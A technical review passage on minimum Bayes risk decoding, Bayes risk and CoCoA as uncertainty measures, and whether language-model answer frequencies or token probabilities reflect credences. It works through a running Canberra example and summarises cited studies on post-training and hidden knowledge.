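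None of these alternatives works through an interface that returns only text. Users can ask the model for an answer different from its previous ones, but as Sato notes, this changes the distribution. Without the probabilities under both prompts, they can't calculate weights to correct for the change. Independent sampling is then the only unbiased option, although adaptive stopping rules can reduce the number of samples needed to flag likely errors.

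## What does minimum Bayes risk decoding add to a candidate set?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding adds no new replies to a candidate set. It scores the existing ones by their average similarity to the model's other replies and picks the one with the highest score. Researchers have mostly used it to get better translations and summaries, but some now use its scores to measure how uncertain a model is.

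Those scores can accurately describe the model's distribution. But MBR gives higher scores to replies that agree with many others, so a list of the highest-scoring replies is not a sample of what the model tends to say.

### Hypotheses and references

MBR uses two sets of replies. The *hypotheses* are the replies it can choose from, and the *references* stand for the model's output distribution. (Translation researchers often call these pseudo-references, since a reference in their field is normally a human translation.) For a set of hypotheses $H$, a set of references $R$ and a similarity measure $u$, the chosen reply is

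$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u(h, r).$$

The average in this formula estimates the hypothesis's *expected similarity* to a random reply from the model:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, u(h, y).$$

*Bayes risk* is a reply's expected loss. If the loss is one minus the similarity, the reply with the highest expected similarity has the lowest risk.

Many researchers use the same replies as both hypotheses and references, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of replies. With 1,024 replies, there are more than a million comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) lists this growth among the method's drawbacks.

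The choice of similarity measure can change the answer completely. The strictest measure is exact match, which is 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise. A reply's expected similarity is then just its probability, so the best hypothesis is the mode. As Eikema and Aziz point out, searching for the mode is therefore a special case of MBR. A looser measure gives 1 to any two replies with the same meaning. In the Canberra example, the two measures give:

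| Hypothesis | Expected exact match | Expected same-meaning match |
|---|---|---|
| Any one phrasing of "Canberra" | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Melbourne | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (empty reply) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Exact match picks "Sydney" and same-meaning match picks "Canberra", although the model and its probabilities are the same.

### Why the best-scoring replies are not a sample

With same-meaning match, the eight phrasings of "Canberra" take the top eight places. Although 36% of the model's replies are something other than Canberra, a researcher who used the top eight as a candidate set would see only one answer and might conclude that the model is certain.

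MBR can pick an answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose a model estimates how many guests came to a party. It outputs 10 in 45% of samples, 90 in another 45%, and 50 in the remaining 10%. If the loss is the distance between two numbers, the average loss is 40 for either 10 or 90, but only 36 for 50. MBR therefore picks 50, a reasonable compromise between the two common answers.

Expected similarity doesn't have this problem. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, it is an average over the model's replies, so ancestral samples estimate it without bias. If similarity is measured by same-meaning match, the estimate is the share of samples that give the same answer as the hypothesis. It is therefore the reference set and the scores calculated from it that can be faithful to the model.

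Using the same replies as both hypotheses and references makes the scores slightly too high, because each reply is also compared with itself. With ten samples, a "Canberra" reply has an average score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.68 instead of 0.64. If 30 samples are all different, exact match gives each a score of 1/30, even if its true probability is one in a million. Picking the highest score biases the result further upward, as it does with self-consistency. Researchers can remove both biases by scoring the chosen reply again with new references.

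### How good are the chosen translations?

Eikema and Aziz tested MBR on the translation models whose samples they had studied. For each sentence, they drew 30 ancestral samples, used them as both hypotheses and references, and measured similarity with METEOR. These are the average METEOR scores on the test data:

| Method | German pairs | Nepali and Sinhala pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
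| MBR with 30 samples | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| Best of 30 samples, picked using the human translation | 38.3 | 28.9 |

MBR scored much higher than a random sample in both groups. It scored lower than beam search on the German pairs and higher on the others, where the models had little training data. That gain over beam search came entirely from translation into Nepali and Sinhala, where MBR was ahead by 3.6 and 4.5 points. It was behind by 0.6 and 0.7 points for translation from those languages into English. MBR also had an advantage over beam search because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to score them.

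The results still show that a set of samples contains useful information even when no translation appears twice. If 1,000 samples are all different and one is empty, counting can't distinguish the empty one from the rest. But the empty translation has almost nothing in common with the other 999, so its expected similarity is very low and MBR won't pick it.

### Which references work best?

The best way to generate hypotheses may differ from the best way to generate references. Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*. They used translation models for English paired with German and Russian, with 100 replies in each set, and measured similarity with COMET, a neural network that rates translations. One of the sampling methods was *epsilon sampling*, which discards every token whose probability is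 below a threshold, here 0.02.

The table shows averages over the four translation directions. The hypothesis column gives the score of the best reply in each set, picked using the human translation. The reference column gives the score of the MBR output when the hypotheses always came from epsilon sampling.

| Source of the replies | Used as hypotheses | Used as references |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 85.1 | 85.9 |
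| Beam of 100 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Epsilon sampling | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.6 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 87.7 | 86.2 |

Ancestral samples were the worst hypotheses but better references than a beam. The choice of references made only a small difference, though, and every version of MBR beat ordinary beam search with a width of 5, which scored 84.2.

Ancestral sampling came third, which suggests that the best references are not the ones that match the model's own distribution. The "true distribution" in the paper's title is the distribution of human translations. Ohashi and colleagues ranked the reference sets by the distance from the human translation to its 25 nearest references. This ranking agreed closely with the ranking by MBR quality, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. Covered mass predicted MBR quality poorly, with correlations of at most 0.35, and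 in the opposite direction to the one expected.

This is good but limited evidence that references work better when they resemble human translations. Each correlation was calculated from only six reference sets, two of which came from the same sampling method. The result also depends on the number of neighbours. When the researchers used all 100 references instead of the nearest 25, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.37.

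Varied references can also help for a reason that has nothing to do with matching a distribution. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, compare MBR's score for a hypothesis with the score a human would give. If $q$ is the human score, $u_j$ the similarity to reference $j$, and $\bar u$ the average similarity, then

$$(q - \bar u)^2 = \operatorname{avg}_j (q - u_j)^2 - \operatorname{avg}_j (\bar u - u_j)^2.$$

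The error of the average equals the average error of the individual scores minus their spread. Suppose the human score is 0.7. If two references give 0.5 and 0.9, each is off by 0.2, but their average is right. If both give 0.5, their average is off by 0.2 too. Variety helps when the individual errors cancel out. Kamigaito and colleagues also prove that the average individual error and the spread share a component, so it is hard to increase the spread without also increasing the individual errors.

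Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 may give the best translations partly because it discards translations that the model would sometimes give. This is a reason for caution when using it to study what the model believes.

### How a biased reference set changes the result

In the Canberra example, we can calculate the effect of different references exactly. All rows use same-meaning match:

| References | Canberra's score | Sydney's score | MBR picks |
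|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own distribution | 0.64 | 0.20 | Canberra |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.37 | Canberra |
| Beam of 3, weighted by probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | Sydney |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 0 | 0.63 | Sydney |

At a temperature of 0.5, MBR picks the right answer but scores it 16 points too low. Picking the right answer therefore doesn't prove that the references are faithful.

### How a biased similarity measure changes the result

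A poor similarity measure can do as much damage as poor references. Suppose a measure based on shared words gives any two different phrasings of "Canberra" a similarity of $s$. Each phrasing then has an expected similarity of 0.08 + 0.56$s$. If $s$ is below about 0.21, minimum Bayes risk decoding again selects "Sydney", even with perfect references.

Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, found a similar problem in practice. They used 1,024 samples per sentence as both hypotheses and references, and measured similarity with BLEURT, another neural network that rates translations. Professional translators then marked the errors in the output. The table shows some of the English–German results:

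| Translation | BLEURT (higher is better) | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 76.1 | 0.55 |
| MBR, epsilon sampling, temperature 1 | 78.6 | 1.04 |
| MBR, ancestral sampling | 78.9 | 1.16 |
| MBR, epsilon sampling, temperature 2 | 79.6 | 1.26 |
| Beam of 4 | 74.4 | 1.36 |

MBR beat beam search according to both BLEURT and the translators. But among the MBR settings, the one with the highest BLEURT score had the worst human score. Every MBR setting got a higher BLEURT score than the human translation, even though the human translation had about half as many weighted errors. With so many samples to choose from, MBR tends to find translations that BLEURT overrates.

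Epsilon sampling probably helped by removing bad hypotheses, judging by the results of Ohashi and colleagues. It can also remove a lot of probability mass. In one example from Freitag and colleagues, tokens that each had a probability below 0.02 had a combined probability of 21.4% at a single step.

Some similarity measures also depend on the order of comparison. BLEU, for example, can change when the hypothesis and the reference are swapped. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) studies this by splitting the MBR score into four parts. Two measure similarity, one in each direction, and the other two measure how typical the hypothesis and the reference each are. The paper writes these parts as probabilities, but they are rescaled similarity scores, not the language model's own probabilities.

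Sakai and colleagues weighted each part separately and tried nine values for each weight. The effect of the weights depended more on the similarity measure than on the task. For BLEU and for BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, quality improved when typical references counted for more. That may help MBR pick a better output, but it moves the scores further from how often the model gives each reply. The method chooses outputs and does not measure uncertainty. The gains can also be small. Weights tuned on one year's English–German test raised the next year's score from 50.05 to 50.18 on chrF, which measures overlap between short character sequences.

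### Bayes risk as a measure of uncertainty

If even the best hypothesis has a low expected similarity to the model's replies, those replies must differ a lot. The lowest Bayes risk is therefore a natural measure of uncertainty. In the Canberra example, it is 0.80 with exact match, which is the zero-one uncertainty of the reply, and 0.36 with same-meaning match, which is the zero-one uncertainty of the answer. Bayes risk thus includes the single-output measures as special cases.

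*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) also bases its measure of uncertainty on expected similarity. It describes the model's distribution as "a subjective belief about the true data distribution", but the argument is about a user who trusts the model enough to use its distribution to make a decision. It doesn't require the model to have beliefs of its own.

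Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, show what Bayes risk can guarantee about errors. If a question has one correct answer $\ell^*$, then the average loss of the model's replies compared with that answer is at least the minimum Bayes risk:

$$\min_{\ell} R(\ell) \le R(\ell^*).$$

This is true because the correct answer is one of the options over which the minimum is taken. A Bayes risk of 0.36 in the Canberra example means that at least 36% of the model's replies must be wrong, whatever the capital is. The share of wrong replies can also be higher than the Bayes risk. If the capital were Perth, all of the replies would be wrong and the Bayes risk would still be 0.36. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a Bayes risk of zero, even though all of its replies are wrong.

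### Answers with a structure

Tomov and colleagues convert each reply into a form suited to the task, such as a category, a set of answers or a network of facts. They can then build the answer with the lowest risk instead of picking one of the replies. For questions with several correct answers, the loss is the number of items wrongly included or left out, and the set with the lowest risk contains every item that appears in at least half of the replies.

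Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can choose a set that the model never gave, even one with zero probability under the model. Suppose three replies to a question about which oceans border the United States are "Pacific and Atlantic", "Atlantic and Arctic" and "Pacific and Arctic". Each ocean appears in two of the three replies, so the MBR answer lists all three oceans. In an example from the paper, the replies are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". No ocean appears in half of them, so the MBR answer is an empty set, although every reply named an ocean.

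The researchers tested four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families with 20 samples per question. On questions with several answers, Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.89 errors per question with beam search, 0.84 when minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picked one of the samples, and 0.73 when MBR built a new set. On trivia questions with a single answer, MBR was no better than beam search.

They also compared Bayes risk with six established measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy. Bayes risk predicted answer quality best for four of the five types of structure and was competitive for the fifth, single-answer questions. All samples used the models' default temperature and truncation settings, so these scores may not describe the unaltered distributions.

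The meaning of Bayes risk also depends on the structure. In one of their tests, each reply was a list of probabilities for the possible answers, so the risk measured how much these lists differed from one another. A model that output "64% Canberra, 36% Sydney" every time would have a Bayes risk of zero, even though those probabilities show uncertainty about the answer.

### CoCoA

Bayes risk based on similarity ignores the probability of the particular reply that the model gave. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two by multiplying them. For a reply $y^*$ and $M$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_M$, a common version of their score is

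$$U = -\log p(y^* \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - s(y^*, y_i)\bigr).$$

The average on the right is the dissimilarity score that Fadeeva and colleagues estimated with beams. They also tried beams in CoCoA. CoCoA scores a reply the model has already given, so its hypothesis set needs only one member.

The main experiments scored greedy answers from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The table shows how well different scores predicted quality, measured by the prediction–rejection ratio and averaged over the three models:

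| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reply | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Dissimilarity | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| CoCoA | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.303 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |

The combination beat both of its parts, by a wide margin in translation but only slightly in question answering. Multiplying the two parts worked better than adding them, and measuring dissimilarity to the given answer worked better than averaging the dissimilarity between all pairs of samples.

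CoCoA spends much of its computation on generating samples, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may be too slow when speed is critical. CoCoA Light trains a small network to predict the dissimilarity from the model's internal activity, so it needs samples only during training. It did almost as well as CoCoA.

CoCoA predicts errors well, but its score doesn't faithfully describe the answer distribution because it depends on the probability of the exact wording. In the Canberra example, "Sydney" scores 1.61 × 0.80 = 1.29 and a phrasing of "Canberra" scores 2.53 × 0.36 = 0.91, so CoCoA correctly assigns "Canberra" the lower uncertainty. If the model instead had 64 phrasings of "Canberra" with a probability of 0.01 each, its probability of answering Canberra would still be 0.64, but each phrasing would score 4.61 × 0.36 =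 1.66. "Canberra" would then look more uncertain than "Sydney" only because the same probability was split among more phrasings.

### References from several models

A single model's replies can't show how much its answers depend on chance differences between training runs. Suppose one training run produces a model that always answers "Canberra" and another produces one that always answers "Sydney". Each has a Bayes risk of zero, but their pooled replies have a risk of 0.5.

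In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) improve MBR by averaging the expected similarity over several versions of a model, weighted by how plausible each version is given the training data. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that they trained to translate English into German, ordinary MBR scored 19.7 BLEU. Pooling replies from four versions based on one training run raised the score to 20.9, and pooling them from four separately trained versions raised it to 21.2. All three methods used the same number of comparisons.

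They also used expected similarity to decide when a German–English translation system should decline to answer. If the score is a good guide to quality, the remaining translations should get better as the system declines more of the low-scoring ones. This worked with ancestral samples from a single model, and worked better with samples pooled from several models. It failed completely with beam search translations from a single model. The translations in a beam tend to be variants of one another, so their average similarity is presumably high even when the model is unsure.

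## Do answer frequencies amount to degrees of belief?

Even if a researcher removed every sampling and grouping error and knew that a model answers "Canberra" 64% of the time, the model might not be 64% sure of that answer. Whether answer frequencies measure credences depends on what counts as a credence and on how training shapes the frequencies.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street first argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally, rather than using "the model is 64% confident" as shorthand for a useful number that engineers can extract. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and they worry that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real degree of confidence to report or misreport.

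Keeling and Street are more tentative about whether such credences exist, concluding that credences in language models are plausible but that the evidence (as of 2024) is inconclusive. *Mentalists* think that a credence is a real mental state that, together with an agent's desires, explains its behaviour, while *behaviourists* think that it is a number a theorist derives from the agent's choices. Keeling and Street think researchers assume the mentalist view, because researchers use credences to explain how models work. The most promising argument for such mental states is that they would explain what models can do, such as describe a simulated space after moving around it through text commands. But statistical patterns in language might explain that too.

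Finally, they claim that the usual methods of measurement may fail even if models do have credences. Researchers measure credences by asking a model to state its confidence, counting its answers over repeated trials, or reading the probability it assigns to a word such as "True". The confidence a model states depends partly on chance. It might report 95% on one run and 80% on the next, so a single report can't be relied on to match its credence.

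Counting answers averages out this chance variation, but the count depends on settings the user chooses. If a model has a credence about Canberra, it is presumably encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Settings such as temperature and truncation change the answer frequencies but not the weights.

Keeling and Street accept that sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation solves this problem. Developers typically train models at that temperature, so the value is not arbitrary. But these settings only link answer frequencies to the output distribution. Keeling and Street say we still lack a positive reason to link the frequencies to credences.

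Human behaviour gives no reason to equate answer frequencies with degrees of belief. Someone who is 64% sure that Canberra is the capital, and who wants to be right, will answer "Canberra" 100% of the time. For a model's answer frequencies to equal its degrees of belief, it would have to choose answers in proportion to its confidence, which is a poor strategy for getting questions right.

### Can a formula turn token probabilities into credences?

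Researchers can also skip the sampling and try to read a credence directly from token probabilities. This takes what Keeling and Street call a *bridge principle*, a rule that links the probabilities of tokens to a degree of belief in a proposition. Suppose someone asks a model "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and the first token of its reply has these invented probabilities:

| First token | Probability |
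|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.14 |
| "No" or "no" | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Something irrelevant, such as "triangle" | 0.04 |

The *simple* principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. It fails because "Sure" and "Absolutely" also affirm the claim.

The *additive* principle sums the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which gives 0.64. The denials sum to only 0.20, so the two credences total 0.84, although credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1. Grouping replies by meaning does the same summing for open questions, so anyone who treats the answer distribution as belief is using a version of this principle.

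The *normalised* principle divides the affirmative total by the total for affirmations and denials, which gives 0.64/0.84 = 0.76. It excludes the probability of "triangle" because that answer expresses no attitude to the claim. But it also excludes "Probably", which does express an attitude.

A more complex rule could include "Probably", but Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the token's probability with the confidence the word expresses. One could count "Yes" as 1, "Probably" as 0.7 and "No" as 0, then average these values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, to get 0.75. But people often say "yes" when they are only fairly sure, so the value of 1 is arbitrary.

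Even with a satisfactory rule, rewording a question can change the probabilities. "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" means the same as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", but the model may give "Yes" a different probability. A rule that relies on one wording needs a justification for that choice.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, they propose the Minimal Assent Connection, a principle that assigns strength of belief from next-token probabilities alone. Any such proposal must still address the problem of wording, which recent measurements suggest is large.

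### How much does the wording matter?

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models questions from four datasets, prompting for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then measured the probability that the same model assigned to the tokens of the same answer after different prompts, averaging over tokens so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage. The mean score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt.

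The prompt also changed which answers looked most certain. Token probability's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is better than token probability under one prompt and worse under the other. Most of the change came from the instruction, and asking for a short guess without mentioning confidence produced much of it.

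These scores are for one exact string, so the result is weaker evidence against treating answer frequencies as degrees of belief than it seems. A chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if the sentence would contain the same answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings would remove that part of the effect, but Kim and Kang's experiment doesn't show how much of the shift would remain.

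Stated confidence also had problems. When the researchers gave the model an answer to rate, its confidence in a correct answer depended on how they had written it, and its confidence was nearly the same for correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

### The case for a functional notion of belief

The lack of a simple formula doesn't show that models have no beliefs. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) argues that some recent arguments against the possibility of such beliefs are misguided, and stresses that the question is empirical. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) criticise attempts to debunk the attribution of mental states to language models. Street is one of those colleagues, so the doubts she and Keeling raised about measurement should not be read as a denial that models have minds.

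On a functional view, a state is a belief because of the role it plays. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) proposes four criteria for this role, namely accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One could test whether answer frequencies predict which answers are right, stay about the same when someone rewords the question, and predict what the model does in other tasks. If they did all of this, a sceptic would have to explain what more a degree of belief requires.

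Frequencies do predict accuracy to some extent, as the tests of self-consistency showed, but coherence is harder to achieve. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a next-word predictor's probabilistic predictions about the world must be incoherent, so someone could offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money overall. But Smolin and Wilder point out that people have incoherent beliefs too. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply, from a person who breaks them by holding contradictory beliefs. Goldstein's argument rules out perfect rationality for language models, but it doesn't show that they are exempt from the norms of rationality.

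The strongest evidence on whether models use degrees of belief comes from Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether one inferred number predicts a model's other responses. They asked models for 16 different responses to each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. In highly capable models, predictions of one kind of response from the other ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time.

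They also framed the same decision in three ways. For example, "act if the probability is above 33%" is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

This is good evidence for functional beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder did not measure them by answer frequency. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Someone who thinks models have functional credences could therefore accept these results and still reject answer frequency as a measure of those credences.

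In another experiment, they sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case and asked the model for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. The model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same passage than from those given after a different one. If beliefs form during reasoning, an answer frequency of 64% combines the beliefs from many separate runs, and the model may not have been 64% confident in any of them.

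Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested stated probabilities more strictly, using medical diagnosis. If a stated probability contains all of a model's information about a diagnosis, adding the model's decision about the patient should not improve predictions based on that probability. It did improve them, so the models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

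### Do token probabilities guide behaviour?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured answer probabilities directly and tested whether they predict when a model abstains. They gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to four models, including GPT-4o, and recorded the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

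To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it towards the pattern typical of high confidence reduced abstentions to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised them to 66.5%. However, they found this pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions on which it didn't. The pattern may therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, which makes the causal evidence less clear.

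GPT-4o's probabilities also needed a large correction before they matched its accuracy. The best correction was equivalent to a temperature of 4.1, which, with two options, would turn 0.99 into about 0.75. The corrected probabilities explained 15.3% of the variation in abstention by one measure, compared with 6.3% for the original ones. This fits poorly with the idea that a temperature of 1 reveals a model's credences. The original probabilities still contain the information, but a different scale fits the model's behaviour better.

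### Different measures in the same models

If answer frequencies, token probabilities and stated confidence measured one underlying credence, they should agree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They also asked the models for answers with verbal hedges such as "probably", and converted the hedges to numbers based on how native speakers understood them.

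Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by answer frequencies over ten samples, hedges and stated percentages. But the researchers measured calibration against the correct answers, and Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can genuinely hold miscalibrated beliefs. The ranking therefore shows which measure a user should trust, but doesn't establish which is closest to what the model believes.

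The difference between token probabilities and answer frequencies is also not evidence of two kinds of confidence. When the answer is a single letter, the prompt is the same and the temperature is 1, frequencies converge on token probabilities as the number of samples grows. Any difference must therefore come from the small number of samples, the prompts or the sampling settings, which Terranova and colleagues left at each model's defaults. For the same reason, close agreement between the two measures would not independently confirm a belief.

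Stated confidence is more of a separate measure. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, it correlated only at about 0.3–0.4 with corrected token probability. It was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability. Token probability also helped predict abstention after they accounted for stated confidence. If a belief is whatever guides a model's behaviour, neither number fully captures it. Kumaran and colleagues think both are partial readings of a richer internal state.

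Asking a model for one measure of confidence can also make another less accurate. Terranova and colleagues found that the calibration error of the option letter's probability (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the model also had to express its confidence in words. Without answer options, token probabilities no longer had the lower error. The average token probability had an error of 0.537 and hedges had an error of 0.490, so neither was much use.

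### Predicting what people write

Pretraining offers part of the reason Keeling and Street were looking for. It scores each next-token prediction with the logarithmic rule, so the model does best if its probabilities match how likely each continuation is, given what it has learned. If every text named the right capital, and the model had too little evidence to tell whether it was Canberra or Sydney, its probabilities would reflect that uncertainty.

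People make mistakes, tell jokes and write fiction, so the text a model learns from includes false answers. Suppose that a model has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra, and also that 20% of people who are asked for the capital write "Sydney". It should give "Sydney" a probability of 20%. Another model might also give "Sydney" 20%, because it has learned that writers always get the capital right but has only weak evidence about which city it is. No number of samples from this one prompt can distinguish the two models.

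Hofweber and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a model with only pretraining may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that you are a chef. Pretraining optimizes a model's internal states only for predicting text, and a false picture of the world could serve that purpose very well. Post-training could change this if human raters reward truthful answers, because being true would then be part of the internal states' function.

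Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that estimating how texts are distributed and predicting a good response call for different distributions, so the probability a model assigns to a token is not the probability of the event the token describes. They recommend asking the model to include a probability in its reply.

*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "roll a six-sided die". Both models always gave a possible outcome, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the true odds. If a model answers "4" to the die prompt nine times out of ten, it may just tend to give that reply, rather than believe that dice land on 4 nine times out of ten.

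### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-training can give a model many such favourites. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the *branching factor*, the effective number of choices a model has at each token. If the replies have total entropy $H$ (in natural logarithms) and are $N$ tokens long, it is

$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

A model that always chose evenly among six tokens would have a branching factor of 6. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories. They sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.9, so the figures describe slightly truncated distributions. Post-training divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and could reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply.

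The largest reduction, about tenfold, was on a task whose prompts were random characters. There are no facts to know about random characters, so a narrower distribution can't simply mean that the model has become surer of the facts.

Yang and colleagues think that post-training mostly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already favours a narrow range of continuations. To test this, they let a base model write most of each reply but had a small post-trained model supply a word whenever the base model was very uncertain. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor fell. The training stage that reduced it more differed between two sizes of OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, learning from example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and learning from preferences between answers by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter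 model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

Sampling settings matter less when the distribution is narrower. When the researchers changed the temperature from 0.6 with truncation to 1 without it, the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 70B on science and maths questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the post-trained version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Keeling and Street's objection about settings therefore matters less in practice for some assistants, though an 8-billion-parameter assistant still lost about a fifth of its accuracy.

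Post-training can narrow the style of a model's replies without changing how often it gives each answer. If the model in the Canberra example learned to use only one of its eight phrasings, the effective number of replies would fall from 10.2 to 2.7, but it would still answer "Canberra" 64% of the time. If replies were grouped by meaning, the effective number would stay the same. The branching factor counts token choices, so it can't show whether the answer shares have also changed.

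Multiple-choice questions can show this because a single letter leaves almost no room for style. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, generally made token probabilities and answer frequencies better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. Post-training would improve the separation if it removed some of the variation that comes from imitating many different writers. The worse calibration suggests that it also distorts the probabilities. A higher answer frequency in an assistant is therefore still a sign of a more reliable answer, but a frequency of 95% is weak evidence of a 95% credence.

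## Can a model know an answer that it almost never generates?

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives each answer can miss information that the model encodes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that language models sometimes answer a question wrong 1,000 times in a row, even though a classifier trained on their internal activity ranks the right answer above all the wrong ones. They use the term *hidden knowledge* for information that a model encodes but doesn't express in its outputs.

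### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers in all their wordings and $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones. If $S$ gives each answer a score, the model's knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|A| \times |B|}, \qquad a \in A,\ b \in B.$$

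A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save compute.

*External* scores use only the model's token probabilities. The researchers tested three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability normalised for length, and *P(True)*. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer and compared the probabilities of the replies "correct" and "incorrect". The *internal* score comes from a linear classifier that takes as input the model's *hidden states*, the numbers the network computes between the input text and the token probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a significantly higher $K$ than every external score.

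One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
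| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The classifier ranks the candidates perfectly, but its highest score is only 0.465. Read as a probability, that score would make even "Volvo Buses" more likely wrong than right. A perfect $K$ therefore does not show the model's credence in an answer.

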